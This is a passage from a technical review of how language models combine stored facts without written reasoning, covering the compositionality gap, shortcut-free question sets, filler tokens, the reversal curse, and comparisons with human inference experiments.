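Press, Zhang and colleagues gave this measurement its name in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The compositionality gap, which Yang and colleagues also use, is the share of questions that a model gets wrong among those whose parts it gets right. Suppose that a model answers 100 two-hop questions, with these results:

| First fact alone | Second fact alone | Questions | Combined answer right |
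|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

The gap depends only on the top row. The model knew both facts for 60 questions and failed to combine them in 36, so the gap is 36/60, or 60%. Its accuracy over all 100 questions is 27%, but that figure mixes failures to combine facts with failures to know them. The model also got three questions right when it didn't know one of the facts, so it can reach right answers without combining facts, and it may have done so for some of the 24 it got right in the top row.

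Press and colleagues found that larger models did not have a smaller gap. Larger models knew more single facts and answered more combined questions correctly, but their single-fact scores improved faster.

### Signs of each hop inside the network

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues offered a possible reason for this after looking for the two hops inside LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer".

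For the first hop, the researchers measured how strongly the model's activations at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to the word "Stevie". They then replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller". If the signal for "Stevie" was stronger with the right song, they counted this as a sign that the model had identified the singer. For the second hop, they shifted the activations in the direction that strengthened "Stevie" and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Each sign would appear half the time by chance.

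The sign of the first hop appeared in 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The sign of the second hop appeared in 64% and 61%, respectively. The larger model was therefore better at working out who the singer was, but no better at using the result. Both signs occurred together in 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely by question type, and in the largest model 12 of the 52 types had both signs in more than 64% of prompts.

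These percentages are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer gave the highest value. They also record only the direction of a change, so a model can show both signs and still name the wrong mother. The method therefore provides evidence that a pathway exists but doesn't measure how often it produces the answer.

### Two ways to be right without combining anything

Later that year, the same five researchers examined the answers themselves in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). Their example is the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States.

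A model could reach that answer without using 1984 if it has learned to connect "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" directly, because they appear together in many documents. This is the co-occurrence shortcut. A model could also answer "United States" because sentences about Olympic host countries often end that way, whoever they mention. This is the frequency shortcut.

Co-occurrence is hard to avoid with famous people. Yang and colleagues took the questions that Press and colleagues had built around celebrities and searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for each celebrity and answer. The two appeared together in at least one document for 85% of the 8,693 questions. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu. A single shared document doesn't mean that a model learned the shortcut,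 so the 85% are only at risk of being answered that way. More questions may be at risk, because the search covered one collection and did not include every alternative name.

### How to filter for both

Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of questions meant to be free of these shortcuts, from pairs of facts in the database Wikidata. They left out pairs whose first and last items are likely to be linked directly, such as a novel and the creator of its main character, who is the novel's author. They also left out questions that a different, better-known fact would answer. This rules out their own Olympics example, because the answer is the United States, where Johansson was born. They excluded universities whose names reveal their country, such as the University of Washington, as well.

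About 100,000 questions remained. The team then searched roughly 4.8 billion documents from six public collections and removed every question whose first and last items appeared in the same document under any of their known names, which left 7,232. The companies behind most leading models don't publish their training text, so this search only approximates a search of what the models were trained on. As a check, the team extended the search to the web through Google, and the strongest results held up.

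The frequency shortcut depends on the model, so the filter for it has to run during the test. As in the partial-input checks on bAbI, the team repeated each question with the person's name removed ("In the year the person was born…") and again with the whole description of the year removed. If the model answered both the full question and either stripped version correctly, the question no longer counted.

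If this filter removes 9 of the 24 right answers in the worked example, the model is right on 15 of the remaining 51 questions, or 29%, and the gap rises from 60% to 71%. The filter removes only questions that the model got right, and the model may have answered some of those by actually combining facts, so the filter tends to make models look worse than they are.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. They report latent composability, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly without written reasoning, out of those whose parts it knows. This is the complement of the compositionality gap. The table shows it for the two best models.

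| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The two models combined facts correctly more than four times out of five when a country linked them, and about one time in sixteen when a year did. The overall scores are low mainly because a year is the link in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. GPT-4o would have scored about 45% on a set with equal numbers of each kind. An overall score for two-hop reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of questions.

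The country result is also based on much less evidence, only 166 questions. Of these, 138 begin with a university, and the team removed only the universities whose country was obvious. A name in Portuguese or Polish still narrows down the country, so the first hop may be easier in these questions than in ones where the model has to recall someone's birth year.

Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often during training. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that small transformers could use a fact as the second hop only after training on it in that role. But the first hop also differed. When Yang's team examined Mistral 7B on questions whose individual facts it knew, they could read the bridge entity from its activations more often when it was a country than when it was a year, so the model was already weaker at the first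 hop on the questions about years.

GPT-4o got 92.8% of the questions right with a chain of thought and 7.6% without one. The difference between countries and years was also far smaller with a chain of thought. Larger models were only slightly better at latent reasoning. The comparison used only questions whose parts every model knew, because a model that knows more obscure facts would otherwise face harder questions. On a shared set, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points.

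Models scored about three times as high on a second set, built with nearly the same mix of question types but no filtering. Some of the gap may exist because the filter tends to discard good answers, but it is hard to explain a threefold difference that way alone.

OLMo 7B allowed a stricter check because its developers published all of its training text in order. Researchers could confirm that the first and last items of a question had never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 questions whose parts the model knew at some stage of training, it answered 13 correctly at some point, which is not many. In 12 of these, it learned the single facts before the combined answer, as one would expect if it was combining them.

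### Questions that nobody would write

A dataset from January 2026 makes co-occurrence unlikely by joining unrelated facts. Each question starts with a number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death, and uses it to look up something else. One might ask which element has an atomic number equal to Mozart's age at death. Mozart died at 35, and element 35 is bromine. A three-hop version could go from Mozart's age to the 35th state to join the United States, West Virginia, and then to that state's motto.

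The question types have many possible answers, so always giving the most common one scores below 5%. The dataset also avoids steps that a model might not need to look up. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common phrase that it is practically another name for Andrew Johnson, so a question that starts with it has one hop fewer than it seems.

Unlike the SOCRATES results, the scores on this dataset are plain accuracy over all questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so a strong 2025 model can recall nearly all of the facts. An older model such as GPT-4, which scored 9.7% on two-hop questions, may have missed some because it hadn't learned the facts.

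The wording of the prompt changed the scores considerably. Every prompt began with 10 or 20 solved examples. Some also had filler tokens after the question, which are irrelevant text, here the numbers from 1 to 300. The model still had to answer as soon as the filler ended. The table gives accuracy in %.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
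|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports the same effect in mathematics, where filler raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. Models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler. A standard transformer runs all its layers at every filler position, so it has more places to look things up but not more layers for doing one look-up after another. The gain therefore probably comes from parallel work.

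Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain because users can't turn off its reasoning. To work around this, the test supplied the start of the model's reply and marked any answer returned with reasoning as wrong. If the model still did some hidden reasoning, its 60% score is too high. That is less likely because every model scored at or near chance on the four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped most.

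If joining two facts succeeds 60% of the time, two joins in a row should succeed 36% of the time, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 34% on three hops. Three joins should succeed about 22% of the time. The actual drop to chance is steeper, as if the model had no layers left for another step.

The hard part seems to be doing the steps in sequence. When asked to add two recalled numbers that can be looked up in parallel, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 85.7%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they scored 36.0% and 7.3%. Wang and colleagues' small transformers also had trouble with look-ups that depended on each other, but not with comparisons.

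The choice of facts can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% on the full set and 52% on a subset of better-known facts, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, so Gemini's lead shrank from 29 points to one. Claude Opus 4 did better on the full set than its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models don't always do better at this.

### Models released later in 2026

The open models that Detkov and colleagues tested got 37–64% of two-hop questions right from memory when they knew both facts, a compositionality gap of 36–63%. On questions with four or more hops, no model got more than 12% right. Their filter against shortcuts is looser than the one behind SOCRATES. They dropped a question if Wikidata directly linked any two items that weren't neighbours in the chain, or if one item's name contained a later one, but they did not search training text. One of their questions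 asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and a film's title and its director's birth year can easily appear on the same page.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have gone further. In a small test of 24 hand-written prompts, it did at least as well on every one as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Both had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens. Four of the prompts ask for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the prompt describes the capital less directly than the one before. The table gives the percentage of right answers over 20 or 50 attempts.

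| How the prompt identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra got most attempts right even when the prompt named neither the capital nor the river. The 20% in the last row is weak evidence, though. Most surnames have four to nine letters, so guessing among a handful of elements could do about as well. Twenty attempts at one question also measure how reliably a model answers that question, not how many such questions it could answer.

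GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, like the small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to use a fact in either hop, so the loop is a natural explanation for the improvement. OpenAI instead attributes it to a more capable model. Comparing the two finished models can't show which explanation is right, because they differ in much more than the loop.

### A seven-sentence question that smaller models fail

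The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% on its two-hop questions, where guessing scores 33.3%. But when a short prompt stated people's birth years and a one-hop question asked about one of them, every model design scored between 99.1% and 100%. With 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, the transformers still answered at least 99.5% of the one-hop questions correctly, but the largest ones lost most of their advantage on two-hop questions.

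Worked examples in the prompt didn't help, and neither did removing the instructions or asking about cities and colleges instead of years. The models could evidently read the sentences, so they failed at the extra step.

Gemini 3 Pro's 60% and these near-guessing scores don't contradict each other, because the tests differ in two ways. The birth-year test is open-book, so its low scores can't be caused by facts the model stored in the wrong layers or never learned. The models it tested were also small and had finished only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, while commercial models go through much further training.

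The closest match among the commercial results is an open-book version of the January questions, which gave Claude Opus 4.5 a look-up table for every hop, such as a list of years and prize winners. When the question and tables were repeated, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. So a larger model can easily do what the 8-billion-parameter models could barely do, at least when the tables let it match words exactly.

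Parameter count may not fully explain the scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the same shape as the 8-billion-parameter transformers but trained on about 15 times as many tokens, and its close relative Llama 3 8B showed some latent two-hop ability in the tests on invented facts by Balesni and colleagues. More training might therefore raise the scores without a larger network. *Physics of Language Models* leaves this open because a single run at that scale cost roughly $100,000. It predicts that a run large enough to learn two hops would still fail at three. The January scores show a similar pattern one hop further along, with models managing two hops fairly often, three less often, and four hardly ever.

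## Comparing the same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on two-hop questions with look-up tables in its prompt than from memory. It knew nearly all the single facts, so its errors from memory came mostly from failing to combine them. For most models the cause of such a gap is less clear, because a low score from memory can also mean that the model never learned the facts.

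### What each score multiplies

When the facts are in the prompt, a model has to read them correctly and then combine them. If it reads the needed facts correctly with probability r and then combines them with probability c, then

score from the prompt ≈ r × c

When the facts are in the weights, the model has to recall both of them, with probability a, and then combine them, with probability c′. It can also get the answer through a shortcut or a lucky guess, which adds some amount g:

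score from the weights ≈ a × c′ + g

Shortcuts and guesses also raise the score when the facts are in the prompt. But a test designer can search a prompt for cues and remove them, while nobody can check everything a model read in training.

In this invented example, a model combines two facts correctly 90% of the time, whether they come from the prompt or its weights. It reads both facts in a prompt correctly 98% of the time, but recalls any single fact from its weights only 70% of the time. When it can't work out the answer, it guesses among ten options.

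| | Facts in the prompt | Facts in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having both facts | 98% | 70% × 70% = 49% |
| Chance of combining them | 90% | 90% |
| Product | 88% | 44% |
| Added by guessing | 1 point | 6 points |
| Score | 89% | 50% |

The scores differ by 39 points although the model combines facts equally well in both cases. A second model that recalled 94% of single facts but combined them only half the time would also score 50% from its weights. A researcher who had only these two 50% scores could not tell the models apart.

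Asking for each fact separately gives an estimate of a, and one minus the compositionality gap is roughly c′, plus whatever shortcuts remain.

Even c′ doesn't measure skill alone, since the way training stored the facts can also make a model fail at two hops. Balesni and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning stores a bridge entity in a form that works poorly for the second hop, and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that models combined facts more often when the facts were written in the form the second hop needs than when the models already knew them.

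### Chatbots that exist only in the training text

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models facts about seven invented chatbots, such as that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompts never mention German. The one-hop prompt asks how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather, and the right reply is in German. The two-hop prompt mentions only the company Latent, so the model also has to use the fact that Latent makes Pangolin.

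| Training text | Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the chatbots | One hop | 2 |
| One sentence per chatbot, repeated 300 times | One hop | 6 at most |
| 300 wordings per chatbot | One hop | 17 |
| 300 wordings, and sample replies from three other chatbots | One hop | 37 |
| The same, and facts linking chatbots to companies | Two hops | 9 |

The one-hop scores are for GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and the two-hop score is for the best model, a LLaMA with 13 billion. One of the seven chatbots always replies with the same sentence. A model that could imitate only that chatbot would average 14%, so 17% is a modest result. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 ranged from 5% to 42% across seven wordings of the test prompt.

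Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does when asked in new words, but they were much worse at behaving as the chatbot does. Recall was nearly perfect, so most failures came from not applying the recalled fact.

Berglund and colleagues also put the instruction in the prompt, for example "Answer the question in German." Accuracy was consistently higher than without it, and the gap was wider for the largest GPT-3 than for one with 6.7 billion parameters. This changes more than where the facts are, because a model that reads the instruction no longer has to connect Pangolin's name with German. Small models often couldn't do the tasks even when told what to do, so some of the improvement with size came from better language skills rather than better use of stored facts.

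### The reversal curse

Several of the same researchers also found a failure that involves only one fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in one set of descriptions and last in the other. Each set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. They then asked the model questions in both orders. In a separate test, they put the fact in the prompt and asked for it in reverse. The table gives accuracy in % for the largest GPT-3 model.

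| Order of the stated fact | Learned in training, same order | Learned in training, reversed | In the prompt, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because reproducing a whole description word for word is harder than producing a name. On the reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name, so it had no weak knowledge that a stricter measure might have missed. More training text, other training settings and a different model, Llama 7B, gave the same result.

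The model reversed the statement perfectly when it was in the prompt, so the problem was recall. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." taught the model to recall the film from the name, but the question starts with the film. In terms of the two products, a is close to zero for the reversed question, so the size of c′ hardly matters.

Berglund and colleagues suspected that real facts are affected too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals, such as a celebrity's mother.

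### The whole training set in the prompt

The test with the fact in the prompt was easier in one respect, because each question came with only the statement it needed, while a fine-tuned model had to pick that fact out of thousands of training documents. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison fairer by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or putting the same set in its prompt, and asking the same questions either way.

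On the invented celebrities, the model got nearly every reversed question right with the documents in its prompt and almost none after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always favoured names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. The near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a missing fact. A later study by some of the same researchers reduced the bias by also training the model to produce random names from the list.

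The prompt had less of an advantage on other material. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy with the facts in the prompt fell considerably. Reversing a statement is no harder with nonsense names, so the drop probably came from difficulty finding and reading the right statement in a long prompt, the step that r represents in the formula.

Their largest test used 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. The 2,200 training documents covered these categories. To answer the questions, the model had to reverse a fact, join two facts, or work out everything about a category from a single fact about its parent.

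Putting the documents in the prompt worked better on average, but fine-tuning alone did better than chance even on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues think other facts helped there. For example, a model that has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can guess that an eagle is a bird without reversing the first fact. Neither method did well on categories with only one known fact. The two conditions also didn't use exactly the same text. The prompt held a random eighth of the documents, because the documents repeated many facts and longer prompts confused the model.

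Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version of the model, did worse on questions that joined two facts when the documents were in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Small models are generally poor at learning from long prompts, so testing only a small model can lead to the wrong conclusion about which method works better.

The researchers also found a way to give fine-tuned models the advantage of having the facts in the prompt. They had a model read the documents in its prompt and write out what followed from them, then fine-tuned on these conclusions as well as the documents. On many of the tests, this matched or beat putting the documents in the prompt. The method is practical, but it weakens the test because the training text now contains some of the conclusions the model is supposed to derive.

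### What written reasoning can and can't repair

Written reasoning can turn a fact stored in a model's weights into text that the model can then read. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train it to try to recall relevant facts in writing before answering.

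On questions that joined two facts, the model then did about as well as one with all the documents in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of invented facts that the model had learned but never practised reasoning about. On this second set, training on written-out conclusions was no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Scores on reversals improved less. Chaudhry and colleagues separated reversals that a model could reach by another route, such as the one about eagles, from strict ones that it could not. Written reasoning helped a lot with the first kind, but on strict reversals the model still scored well below its result with the facts in the prompt. If the only stored fact starts from Daphne Barrington's name and the question gives only her film, the model has no first fact to write down. It can still list possible names, recall what it knows about each and check whether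 the film matches. This raised scores well above chance, but the checks were unreliable.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the same distinction. Written reasoning helps a model use evidence it already has, but doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve a fact stored in the opposite order.

### Small transformers that do better from their weights

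In the studies so far, models usually did better with facts in the prompt than with the same facts in their weights. Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch have often found the opposite. For example, Chan and colleagues' small models generalized by rule from examples learned in their weights and by similarity from examples in the prompt.

These models learned to follow the rule from the prompt when their training sequences could be solved only by finding a rule there, and they applied the skill to new sequences. Adding layers, attention heads or categories didn't have this effect. Among the team's models trained on ordinary text, the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, showed no sign of following the rule from the prompt. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains enough rule-like patterns to teach the skill, but that only large models learn it.

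In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of inference, in which A ranking above B and B above C implies that A ranks above C. Their small transformer received images of handwritten characters from a hidden ranking of seven items, A to G, and had to identify which of two ranked higher. In the main experiments, training covered only neighbouring pairs, such as A and B, and the test used pairs further apart.

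| How the model learned | Could it rank items that weren't neighbours? |
|---|---|
| One fixed order, stored in the weights | Yes, and better for items further apart |
| A new order in every prompt, questions on neighbours only | No, except for pairs that included A or G |
| A new order in every prompt, questions on all pairs | Yes |
| Practice at fitting straight-line relationships, then an order in the prompt | Yes, and better for items further apart |

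When each prompt had a new order and the questions were only about neighbours, the network learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label, which was enough for the training questions. The network could also handle A and G, because an item that always ranks higher or always ranks lower must be at one end.

The network that stored a fixed order seems to have placed the items along a line, as if each had a score. If A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's. Training has already combined the facts into the scores, so the network doesn't have to look up two facts and join them when it gets the question. Ranking is therefore a poor guide to family questions, because a single score per person can't represent the fact that Bob's grandfather is Jim.

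Geerts and colleagues also gave seven language models ordering problems and allowed only yes-or-no answers. All but the smallest did better when told to picture the items on a number line than on a circle. The number line helped most when the order in the prompt contradicted real sizes or was unrelated to them. The models also did better when the order matched real sizes, such as whales above dolphins above goldfish. The team links this to knowledge in the weights. But a model that knows whales are bigger than goldfish can answer without any inference, so this is weak evidence that it reasons better from its weights.

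### Does training from scratch explain the disagreement?

Much of the disagreement arises because a small network can use facts in a prompt only if its training taught it to. Zhu and colleagues measured this in small models trained on text about invented families. Each sample family in the text showed relations in both directions, such as father and son. The researchers varied the number of sample families and asked about people for whom the training text or the prompt stated the relation in only one direction.

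When trained with 2,000 sample families, the models got over 95% of the questions right from their weights and almost none from the prompt. As the number of families grew to 200,000, accuracy from the weights fell below 5%, while accuracy from the prompt rose to about 85% on questions and above 95% when the models only had to complete a sentence.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to memory. The network's size stayed the same while the number of names it had to store grew, and adding layers restored much of the lost score. The value of a in the formula fell while the ability to apply the rule improved. The early result also shows that a high score from the weights needn't mean that a model has a general rule. The researchers suggest that a model with few examples relies on which names occur together. However, their prompts contained only one fact and two names, so simple matching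 could also explain some of the later success.

The pretrained models in the other studies had been trained on enormous amounts of text and could already use facts given in a prompt. This explains why Lampinen and colleagues' larger model did better with facts in the prompt than Chan's or Geerts's small networks did. It isn't the full explanation, because some pretrained models also do better with facts in their weights.

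In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on equality, order and inclusion between invented symbols. They kept every existing weight fixed and trained only the lists of numbers that represent the new symbols. In most cases this worked better than putting the same facts in the prompt.

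After training on varied and balanced examples, Llama averaged only 65% and Mistral 60%, compared with 49% for a model that simply copied the proportions of yes and no in the training examples. When the training text held only the facts strictly needed, both averaged 45%, which is worse than guessing. Still, the results show that pretraining on real text doesn't guarantee that models do better with facts in the prompt than with facts in the weights.

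Size probably accounts for part of this, since these are small models, like the Gemini version that did worse with the facts in its prompt. The type of question matters too. Shaki's, Geerts's and Chan's tests require a yes or no, a ranking or a label, and training can build the needed property into the numbers that represent a symbol. In the reversal test, the model must produce a particular name, which requires a path from the question to that name. Shaki and colleagues make a related objection to the reversal curse, that a model that can't produce a name might still judge the reversed statement true.

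### Why BERT could reverse facts and GPT-3 could not

The reversal curse seems to contradict the 2020 experiment, in which BERT scored 98% on held-out symmetric facts. Both training sets stated some facts in both directions, but BERT's did so far more often. Kassner and colleagues' program produced 800 pairs for each of 20 symmetric relations, and about 14,400 of these 16,000 pairs appeared in both directions. Berglund and colleagues included only 30 celebrities in both orders, and increasing this to 100 in a larger run made no difference.

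The number of examples isn't the main reason, though, since Zhu and colleagues trained their next-word models on thousands of families in both directions, and the models still did badly on reversed questions.

The larger difference is that BERT's fill-in-the-blank training gave it practice in both directions, while GPT-3's next-word training gave it practice in only one. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this with results from larger models. After learning facts in one order, GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks, got about 80% of reversed questions right, while Llama got 0%. A change to Llama's fine-tuning raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

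When Kassner and colleagues added relations that never hold in both directions, BERT recognised only 15% of the held-out cases as exceptions. It could recall a stored fact in either direction, but hadn't learned which relations aren't symmetric. GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt, but couldn't recall a stored fact in reverse. The two results are consistent, and neither score alone measures whether a model understands symmetry.

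*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3's problem with reversing facts persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. Most people and things appear rarely in any collection of text, so many facts appear in only one order. Golovneva and colleagues therefore trained models on every passage twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. This greatly improved reversal, and it didn't hurt performance on ordinary tasks when the models had the same amount of original text as models trained normally.

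### Choosing a test

The right test depends on the claim the result is meant to support. A score measured with the facts in the prompt can support a claim about facts in the weights, or the reverse, only if someone has measured both.

| Claim | Test | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| The model can draw conclusions from documents it is given | Facts in the prompt, with invented names and written reasoning allowed | Chain length, amount and type of other text, whether the prompt states the rules, and the score with a needed fact removed |
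| The model has learned a rule | Controlled training text, then new names and new combinations | How many examples showed the rule, how often the model applies it where it doesn't hold, and the scores with the facts in the prompt and in the weights |
| The model can use what it absorbed in training | No facts in the prompt, and questions in both orders | Recall of each fact alone, the number of wordings in training, the score on questions whose facts it knows, and checks for shortcuts |
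| The model can reason without writing | Answer-only, with facts in the prompt and from memory | The score with written reasoning on the same questions, the exact prompt, the chance level, and how many replies wrote out a step |

When testing how a model uses documents, the most useful extra score is often the one with a needed fact removed, because it reveals answers that come from the weights or from a cue. It is usually appropriate to let the model reason in writing before it answers, because people who give a model a report to read rarely forbid this.

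In a test of rule learning, relations that don't follow the rule matter as much as those that do. Marriage holds in both directions, so a model that reverses every relation would get a perfect score on a test that includes only marriages. It also helps to state each problem in both ordinary and invented words, since familiar words alone can raise a score based only on final answers.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on its product manuals and says the assistant "knows" them. If the manuals always put the fault code before the part, the tester should ask for the code given the part, as well as the part given the code. The tester should also ask questions that need facts from two manuals. If the assistant fails, the tester should put the relevant pages in the prompt and ask again. If it then succeeds, the company can give the assistant a search tool, or add reversed and combined facts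 to the training text. If it still fails, more fine-tuning on the same manuals is unlikely to help.

A low score on questions a model must answer without writing out its reasoning has several possible explanations, and results from the other conditions can rule some out. If the model succeeds when it writes out its reasoning, it has the facts and the rule. If it also succeeds without written reasoning when the facts are in its prompt, the difficulty is in using stored facts without writing them down. Testers who can't see a model's reasoning, as with some commercial systems, should say so, because if the model reasoned in hidden text, the score belongs to a different condition.

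## Whether people infer without the facts in front of them

Kassner and colleagues left the facts out of the prompt partly because people can draw conclusions from facts they learned long ago. Psychologists have a good deal of evidence on this, mostly from two laboratory procedures, but it supports only part of the comparison between people and models.

### Two pairs that share an object

In associative inference, a person learns that A goes with B and later that B goes with C, then judges whether A goes with C. In an example from *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, the person sees pictures of coffee and a blanket side by side and makes up a story that connects them. Another trial pairs the blanket with cherries. In the test, the coffee appears with three other objects, and the right choice is the cherries. The blanket is the bridge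 entity and isn't on the screen, so the task is much like a closed-book two-hop question.

In *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization*, Banino, Koster and colleagues (2016) gave 24 students and recent graduates 80 such trios of objects to learn. They saw each pair once, for 2.5 seconds. In the test, they chose between two objects, so guessing would score 50%. The wrong object came from another trio, so they could not succeed by picking the only familiar one.

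In this first experiment, people knew an inference test was coming and took it after every 16 trios. In a second experiment, the team told 21 other people to keep the pairs as separate as possible, showed them all 80 trios, and then gave them a surprise inference test. The table gives accuracy in %.

| Question | Inference test expected | Inference test a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Does A go with B? | 93 | 89 |
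| Does B go with C? | 89 | 80 |
| Does A go with C? | 83 | 66 |

We can estimate how much of the loss on the last question comes from forgetting. After a correction for guessing, people in the first experiment knew about 86% of the A–B pairs and 78% of the B–C pairs. If the two are independent, they knew both pairs for 67% of the trios. If they combined the pairs whenever they knew both and guessed otherwise, they would score 84%. They scored 83%, so they had almost no compositionality gap. The same calculation for the second experiment predicts 73%, but people scored 66%, so some seem to have known both pairs without connecting them. The estimate is rough, because a person who remembers one pair of a trio may be more likely to remember the other. The second group also had to remember the pairs for longer, so the surprise may not be the only cause.

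Another experiment links inference to memory more directly. In *Memory recall involves a transient break in excitatory-inhibitory balance*, people learned to pair sounds with pictures and pictures with outcomes, then had to infer the outcome from the sound. They succeeded only for sounds whose pictures they could later recall, and they could recall only 55% of the pictures.

### Working out an order

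In transitive inference, a person learns neighbouring pairs from an ordered list and then judges pairs that are further apart, as in the test that Geerts and colleagues gave to small transformers. Kumaran (2013), in *Schema-driven facilitation of new hierarchy learning in the transitive inference paradigm*, used pictures of seven galaxies, here called A to G from oldest to youngest. A training trial might show B and C and ask which is older, followed by feedback on the answer. A test trial might show B and E, which have never appeared together, with no feedback. The person has to infer that B is older from the pairs B and C, C and D, and D and E. The test leaves out A and G, the ends of the list, because a person could judge pairs containing them correctly without any inference.

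By the end of training, Kumaran's 30 participants got 89.5% of the neighbouring pairs and 86.0% of the untrained pairs right. They did better on untrained pairs that were further apart. When they then learned a new list of nine galaxies, they averaged 55.2% on the neighbouring pairs and 64.0% on the untrained ones across training. People can apparently have a rough sense of the order while still confusing neighbours.

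Remembering the trained pairs isn't always enough to infer the untrained ones. In *Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations*, Berens and Bird (2022) taught 34 people which wall texture in each of six pairs marked the building that hid virtual gold. The seven textures had a hidden order. One group started with one pair and added the others one at a time, while the other group saw all six mixed together from the start. The two groups remembered the trained pairs about equally well, but the first group did much better on untrained pairs.

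Researchers disagree about how closely memory for learned pairs is linked to the ability to draw inferences from them. Wright (2020), in *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research*, notes that memory for the pairs predicts inference in some studies but is statistically independent of it in others. He also cites research in which adults were trained to 100% accuracy on the pairs, but only 60% passed the inference test.

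### When the combining happens

A person might combine the facts while learning them or only when asked the question. On the first account, seeing the blanket with the cherries brings back the memory of the coffee, and the brain stores all three together, so answering the question later takes a single look-up. On the second account, the two memories stay separate until the test, when the coffee brings back the blanket and the blanket brings back the cherries.

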